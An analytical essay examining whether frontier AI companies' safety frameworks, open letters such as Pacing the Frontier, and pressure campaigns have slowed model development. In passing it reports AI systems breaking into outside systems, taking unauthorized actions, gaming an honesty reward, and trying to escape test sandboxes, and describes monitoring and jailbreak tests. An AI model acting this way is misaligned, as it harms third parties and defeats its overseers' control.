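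Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that an earlier version of the filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. The company still launched Opus 4, and nothing it published suggests that the safeguards delayed the launch for long.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. The commitment still affected the release, but Anthropic may have narrowed it because it could not meet the old standard in time. Alternatively, it may have been correcting an unrealistic rule.

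The case of ChatGPT agent is similar but slightly weaker. OpenAI treated it as High in biology in July 2025, again without definitive evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it had set out the necessary safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. Frameworks are meant to prompt this kind of preparation. However, OpenAI had already put a monitor for biological threats on its o3 model in April 2025, while rating o3 below High, so some of the protection would have existed without the new rating.

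Also in July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's first open-weight models in years, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that it still fell short of the High threshold, and released the models on 5 August. The framework called for an assessment but not a delay, and outsiders can't tell whether the models would have been ready in July anyway.

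### OpenAI slows down Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two reasons, and only one of them came from its framework.

The first was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI suspended research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. No capability threshold required these steps, and a company with no framework would have had good reason to do much the same after its models broke into another company's systems.

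The second reason was Astra, which had no part in that attack. On 6 August OpenAI concluded from internal tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even during development. It announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

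OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release. Twenty-five days earlier, it had said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, because the attack had already frightened the company. The best evidence that the framework had an effect is that OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other models. Until 7 August, OpenAI's new monitoring covered training and tests in which capable models used tools. From that day, the company also required monitoring whenever anyone there ran Astra with tools. The attack can explain why OpenAI tightened its security in general, but not why it singled out a model that had not been involved.

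OpenAI says that hardening its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) reported that the pause came when investors were disappointed that OpenAI's revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's. But Altman said new models were still coming soon and the pause would affect later ones.

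Some readers quoted in the same article doubted the story. They suspected that a "safety pause" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell the difference. Their objection is reasonable for the two-week pause, but the case of Astra is easier to check because OpenAI published its reasons in advance, named the threshold and promised to let government agencies and outside organisations test the model.

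The framework was much less useful for deciding when to resume. OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests designed to induce a model to attack nearby systems instead of solving its task, its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. In a test of tricks for obtaining forbidden help with hacking, Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, leaving 8.5% for OpenAI's other filters to catch. A more cautious company could have waited longer given the same results, because the framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently".

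OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Restraint that no framework required

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This is the easiest case in the table for outsiders to check, since anyone could confirm that the model wasn't on public sale. But Anthropic's framework, which had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, had no hacking threshold that would have required the restriction, so Anthropic seems to have acted on its own judgement of the danger.

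The restriction didn't last long. On 28 May Anthropic said it planned to release models with similar hacking abilities to all customers within weeks, citing "swift progress" on safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). It later sold Claude Fable 5 with safeguards and gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. This let it earn money from the ability while still restricting the riskiest form of access. It's hard to estimate what Anthropic lost in the meantime, because the restriction also brought it a lot of publicity.

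Anthropic made several costly decisions inside the company that year as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes them:

- In February it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to an imaginary reviewer and to pile up caveats in order to earn a reward meant for honesty.
- In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as letting models cheat.
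- That spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.
- After its models broke into real systems during tests, it paused the riskier training environments for several weeks, along with outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities.

Anthropic has commercial and safety reasons to fix faulty training, whether or not it has promised to. A model that cheats to earn rewards makes a worse product. It can also be unsafe. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model tried to break out of simulated test systems and attack others.

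Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic had argued it did not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety guardrails. This proved too optimistic, because after Claude's unauthorized actions the company found reasons to pause that its guardrails had missed. It had resumed most of the work by the end of August. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they welcomed the new controls and pauses but that more was needed.

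### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

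At the same time, he announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new advanced models. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). In what it called an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

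No earlier commitment called for any of this. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its old promise to pause. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down alone. He expected it to allow embedded evaluators and leave everything else to an industry-wide agreement. A month later the company did more than that. This is good evidence about the priorities of Anthropic's leaders, and some evidence against the view that written commitments predict a company's behaviour.

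Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that the delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling. Its immediate revenue was therefore safe. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a company listed less than two weeks earlier doesn't prove much, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

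Moving more than 100 engineers to security work is probably better evidence of sacrifice than the delay. Anthropic can make up for a late start by working faster, but those engineers cannot build the next model while they work on security.

Outsiders can hardly check the delay. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. That offers only weak protection, because the claim could be entirely true and still describe a schedule that suited the company. Records of what Anthropic had planned for its computers in November, and how it then used them, would settle the question.

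### How much time does the delay gain?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

The estimate is so low mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. While pretraining is delayed, researchers can still test new methods, improve data and use existing models to help them. When the run starts in January, it can use what they have learned. Six weeks is 42 days, so by this estimate, other progress makes up for about 95% of the delay.

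If that is right, Amodei has overstated the sacrifice as well. A company that loses two or three days of progress hasn't given up much of its lead, although it may sell its next product several weeks later than planned. The forecast could also understate the value of the delay, because it measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic is for them. Better protection against theft might keep the new model out of the hands of a reckless competitor, and better alignment might prevent an accident.

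Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would matter more than the delay if Anthropic kept it in place while AI took over AI research. The wait recurs with every new model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table shows their figures alongside Lifland's medians for two earlier milestones.

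| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of figures come from versions of the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high. For the longer wait, he also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, but Anthropic's promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company can end the experiment whenever it likes.

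The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop building such systems altogether, considers the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days even if all research stopped during each one. Gould and Bostock put the delay at 37 days, because a company continues its research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind the new one.

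Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, even the 60-day wait he wants the law to require would provide only about four months. He can reasonably call Anthropic's version a first step, but it is unlikely to provide the time he says the world needs.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Twenty days before announcing the delay, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Companies call this danger recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of models helps to build a stronger one. The threshold applies if a company observes a large acceleration or expects one. In an amended filing to the American securities regulator on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not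 because of anything it had observed in current ones.

Like the decisions on Opus 4 and Astra, this one came before there was proof. The filing that reported it is an unusually reliable source, because a company can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors in one. There was also outside evidence of acceleration. That month METR, which had examined internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

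Anthropic's original framework would have required a pause if the company crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The February rewrite removed that requirement, so the company could announce that it had crossed one of the most important thresholds and continue its work without breaking a commitment.

Anthropic did slow down soon afterwards. The pretraining run it postponed had been due to start that same month, and the 14-day wait is aimed at the same danger that the threshold describes. Amodei, however, attributed the delay to a recent decision to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. He did not say that the threshold caused it. The assessment quite possibly influenced the decision, but there is no public evidence that it did.

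Anthropic also has a strong reason not to let the threshold stop it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said in its October filing that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and warned that it would lose to its rivals without it. The threshold therefore measures progress toward something Anthropic has told its investors it needs. A rule that required Anthropic to stop because of this progress would be extremely expensive to follow, so this threshold is the most demanding test yet of whether a framework can restrain the company that wrote it.

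### Short tests and late reports

Some companies also seem to have hurried despite their promises, and the best-known cases concern OpenAI. Its staff completed the tests of GPT-4o in a single week in 2024, according to accounts described by Transformer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Also in April 2025, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time.

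OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Automation saves time on questions with fixed answers, but much less when an expert has to discover a danger that nobody has thought to test for. If the reports are accurate, OpenAI tested for longest before it had signed any of the big public commitments, and for much less time afterward.

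The promises may still have helped, since competition might have shortened the tests even further without them. OpenAI also didn't clearly break its word, because neither the White House commitments nor its own framework said how many days a test should last. A company can keep a promise to test every major model and still test each one less carefully than the one before.

Promised reports have also arrived late. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. Google took about as long to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and described the early release as experimental. Both companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. A company that reports late may still have tested its model well, but outsiders can't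 use the report to raise objections before the public starts using the model.

A more serious case predates the commitments. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India before its joint safety board with OpenAI had approved the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account and later confirmed it.

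Companies announce when they act cautiously but rarely when they rush, so comparing the number of these cases with the number of delays in the table would be misleading.

### Has any company refused to build a model?

None of these cases is a refusal to train or release a model. OpenAI restarted its large training run. Anthropic found a way to sell models as capable as Mythos and is due to begin training its postponed model in January. Adding safeguards delays a product slightly or raises its cost, and a company that postpones a product still gets it later. A company that refused would give up the product and perhaps the lead.

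For now, Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, so this promise, unlike the earlier ones, has no threshold to check it against.

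In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defended this position with a simple calculation. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds superintelligence quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival doesn't, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points, so stopping alone is the worse choice even for a company that believes it is running a 20% risk of disaster.

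The calculation depends on Anthropic being right that it is the more careful developer, but its rivals may believe the same about themselves. It also ignores that one company's refusal might persuade other companies, or a government, to stop too. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible partly for this reason, to show China that the United States is serious before negotiating a slowdown.

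Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed common limits on pretraining that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but consider other limits better. The proposed measure, perplexity, tracks how well a model predicts text, and a company could cheat by building a very capable model that scores badly on it. Pachocki's limits would be the first promise since Anthropic's original framework to specify clearly when a developer must stop making its models stronger, but he has proposed them as a joint commitment, and OpenAI has not adopted them alone.

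## What have open letters and researchers' joint statements achieved?

Pachocki's proposal for common limits is the latest of several public calls to slow AI down. Since 2023, researchers and executives have signed four widely reported statements about the dangers of AI. One probably helped bring about the summits that led to the Seoul commitments, and the newest made it easier for rival executives to talk about slowing down. But no frontier developer has said that a letter made it stop training a model, and no government has imposed the pause that one statement called for or the ban that another did.

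| Statement | Demand | What companies would have to do | Signatories among Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | six-month halt to training models stronger than GPT-4 | stop at once | none |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | nothing specific | all three |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | give up a central goal | none |
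| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools to slow AI development | nothing yet | Amodei |

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed only statements that allowed their companies to continue their work. Four statements are too few to establish a general pattern, but an executive's signature seems to be weak evidence of whether the company would agree to stop if asked.

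### A pause, a priority and a ban

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't act quickly. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* counted more than 1,000 signatories soon after publication, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell and some engineers at Google and DeepMind. That count is unreliable because the institute only later began to verify each new signatory, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The total eventually passed 30,000.

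Most people risked little by signing. The Google and DeepMind engineers who signed risked more, since they were asking their own employer to stop work. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks earlier, so a halt to work on systems stronger than GPT-4 would have given him time to catch up.

No lab paused. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had just launched a major model, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Politicians were more responsive. That month, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered with their own open letter. They agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, called for a global summit and promised suitable rules in the act. The final act contains rules for the most capable models, although ChatGPT's popularity had already put the subject on Parliament's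 agenda.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Even people who disagreed completely about the remedy could sign, and the statement did not require companies to do anything.

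A week later the British government mentioned the experts' warning when it announced the summit that took place at Bletchley Park that November. The next summit produced the Seoul commitments, whose deadline prompted several companies to write their first safety frameworks. The statement is therefore the most likely of the four to have changed what companies did, though it contained no requests to them and any effect came through a long chain of events. But Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had discussed AI's risks with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement appeared, and may already have been planning a summit. The connection with the White House commitments of July 2023 is weaker still, because the Biden administration had called the companies' leaders to a meeting on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement.

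The Future of Life Institute's statement of 22 October 2025 went furthest. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed within weeks, including Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, though few had anything to lose by signing. Two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced a new team to pursue "humanist superintelligence", and in December Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage states from regulating AI.

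### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, AI company employees organised a letter asking the US for a way to pace AI, with support from two AI-policy nonprofits (Scott, 2026, in Truthout). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Amodei also signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

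*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It says society might need the option "to buy time", but that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Its signatories therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

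The AI workers did not ask their employers to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Signing was cheap at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, as reported in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of the first day:

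| Company | Signatories | Staff (from LinkedIn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The share of staff who signed was highest at companies whose chief executive had signed and lowest at those that had said nothing. Some of the difference is probably because staff felt freer to sign when their chief executive had, and some because Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. The staff figures may include people in sales and administration, so the share among researchers was probably higher.

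About 4% of the staff of three companies signed, which is too few to be an industry consensus. But the signatories were unusually senior, and each can now see who else signed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed partly because, he wrote, the statement "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. In the assurance game, a lab that assumes its rivals will race lacks this common knowledge.

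The signatories' agreement is narrow, though. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, signed despite opposing any stop. All three could support the letter because it asks only for preparations. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued for it on that basis. He doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for carrying one out.

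Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, considered the letter far too mild. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either the kind of break-in that had just happened or the end of humanity, and that readers and signatories would interpret it differently. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but defended the softer one. He thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and that the letter was about as plain as it could be without losing important signatories.

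### From the letter to the White House

On 12 September 2026, a little over six weeks later, Amodei went beyond the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models, not merely prepare to. In the first step of his plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators so that they can prove they are keeping their commitments. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law gets in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as their compliance can be verified.

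Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He doesn't give the letter as a reason, though the words "pacing the frontier" in his essay link to the letter's website.

He also thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes wrong, so extra time would now be useful. His view of the pause letter is self-serving, since Anthropic was building its own models in 2023, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Supporters of the letter could reply that a pause would also have given governments time to write rules, which they could do without a capable model to study.

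The letter may have influenced Amodei less by persuading him than by showing him that his rivals' scientists would not attack him for what he said in the essay. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. This only partly fits the idea that the letter created common knowledge, because Musk agreed even though his company was the one missing from the letter.

Several other events look like results of the letter because they came soon after it:

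- On 4 August the White House went over a plan for vetting new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials would keep the details secret. The signatories had themselves described monitoring of new models as "already underway".
- In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that traced these talks to an essay Hassabis had published earlier in July.
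- International standards were on the agenda before the letter. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) describes a conversation in mid-June, after which OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that countries and labs were coalescing around a forum for safety standards.

According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman had also talked to White House officials himself about building tools to pace AI, so that the government could use them if it ever needed to. It's therefore difficult to separate the effect of the employees' letter from that of Altman's lobbying for much the same thing, especially since his company had helped to word the letter.

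The White House meeting of 29 September did not give the letter's signatories what they had asked for. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting's purpose as addressing Americans' fears about the technology. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors but includes no tools for pacing AI development. Trump promised the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The week before, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, the closest any government has come to the international effort in the letter. But the channel does not slow AI development, and Trump said he hadn't wanted to do much with China because America was ahead.

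The accord is closer to Amodei's essay than to the letter, since both the accord and the essay call for outsiders to check a company's controls. Amodei notes that the accord recommended steps similar to his first one. He may have influenced it, as he attended the meeting and had publicly argued for such checks. But Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised to, so the administration could have arrived at this list without him.

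### Do the signatories speak for AI researchers?

People can sign an open letter while agreeing with much less than it demands. For *Why They're Worried*, a study done for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories of the pause letter, all of whom read and approved the account of their views. Will Knight reported in Wired that August that relatively few of them saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. Many didn't expect a six-month pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did. A significant number were mainly worried about how fast Google, OpenAI and Microsoft were competing. The people who agreed to an interview may not be typical, but if they are, counting signatures overstates support for a pause and understates worry about competition between AI companies.

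Surveys put the same questions to researchers whether or not they have signed a letter. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% thought it at least 10% likely that advanced AI would cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction. On one version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority.

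Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to take the AI Impacts survey. He read the questions and declined to answer because many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in an existential risk, he told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others declined for the same reason, the survey exaggerates the field's concern. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics have underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

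Self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question beforehand, gave a mean estimate of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The signatories of an open letter are at least as self-selected as an audience. The researchers' survey was only partly self-selected, because its organisers chose whom to invite but not who replied.

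Opinion may have moved since then. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The newer survey differs from the 2023 one in its questions and possibly in whom it covered, so the two don't measure a trend. Still, a majority for slowing down is a much stronger result than the divided opinion found in 2023.

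### Are the letters advertising, protectionism or an excuse?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter thought it promoted the technology it warned about. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors on an influential paper about the harms of language models replied that its reasonable proposals were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted regulators to focus on harms companies were already causing, such as exploitative labour practices. VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate* points out that the letter also mentioned disinformation and impersonation. A bigger problem for the claim that the letter was promotional is that many of the best-known signatories were academics with no model to sell.

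This objection applies better to the 2026 letter, whose signatories build the models and in many cases own shares in the companies. Saying that your products may soon improve themselves beyond human control does make them sound impressive. But the letter followed a break-in at another company, which was not good publicity for OpenAI, and a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. The best reply is evidence from people who don't benefit, such as METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

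Other critics suspect that established companies want rules to keep newcomers out. Adam Thierer, an analyst who generally opposes AI regulation, called it outrageous for the two leading American labs to seek global limits on the whole sector, according to The AI Daily Brief. An earlier Wall Street Journal op-ed, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz republished, argued that the true purpose of AI safety regulation was to suppress open-source development and deter start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups, so it too has an interest in the debate.

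A limit on "the frontier of automated AI development" would at first bind only the few companies that can afford to work there, including most signatories' employers, so in that respect it would hurt incumbents most. But a limit on speed can also preserve the companies' current ranking, because nobody can overtake the leader if everyone must slow down at the same point. Whether the critics are right therefore depends on the design of the tools, which the signatories did not specify. Four days before the letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had published an open letter in favour of models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI supported both letters. Scott argues in Truthout that the two seemingly contradictory letters point toward the same future.

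The most common complaint about the 2026 letter was that the signatories could simply stop. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, summarised it as "Please government, stop the very work I am doing". The signatories had addressed this in the letter, writing that competition punishes a company for slowing down alone. That fairly describes both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't excuse a company from easier steps it can take without its rivals. Amodei's later decisions weaken the excuse further, since Anthropic has let in embedded evaluators and delayed its next model without waiting for any government. Companies could therefore do more alone than the letter implied, but at least one signatory did not carry on exactly as before.

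### Public opinion, law and company conduct

Open letters have probably had the most effect on the public agenda, but the polls can't confirm it. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in one of these polls, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slow. But Americans were already wary in April 2023, when YouGov found that 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Many also have reasons that the letters barely mention. For example, a truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

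Letters seem more useful to officials than to the public. A reader of Mowshowitz's blog who sometimes speaks to policymakers wrote that they know they can't judge which technical warnings matter, so a public statement by credible people gives them cover to act. Sunak's government used the extinction statement in much this way. Another reader predicted, correctly so far, that the 2026 letter would fail because it tried to change American policy rather than pressure managers. He thought the administration would not let international bodies make decisions about a military technology.

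The letters have had little effect on American law. Three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require developers to give embedded evaluators access. That was the first step of Amodei's plan, but it was not among the letter's requests. In November Amodei, who signed the letter, proposed legislation that would also include speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement. His proposal is much closer to those requests, but Congress has passed neither proposal.

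Inside the companies, the letter's influence is easiest to see in what executives say. On the day of the White House accord, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before. But it had first paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, before the letter appeared, and its framework gave it a separate reason to slow down Astra. "Pace" is also vague enough that both people who oppose any stop and people who would consider a ban could accept it, and a company can use it for a two-week delay or a two-year one.

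Schulman had hoped for something more definite. When he signed, he added that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government became involved. Pachocki, who also signed, has since proposed limits on pretraining as one way to do this.

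## Does pressure aimed at one company change its practices?

A campaign that names one company and asks it for one thing is harder to ignore than an open letter to a whole industry, which lets each company wait for the others to respond. Several such campaigns have won concessions from AI developers within days or months. Most of the quick concessions were easy for the company to make. Campaigns against valuable contracts have had mixed results, and no company is known to have slowed its work because a campaign demanded it.

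### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. By mid-April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter, which the Software Ethics Casebook quotes, asked Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

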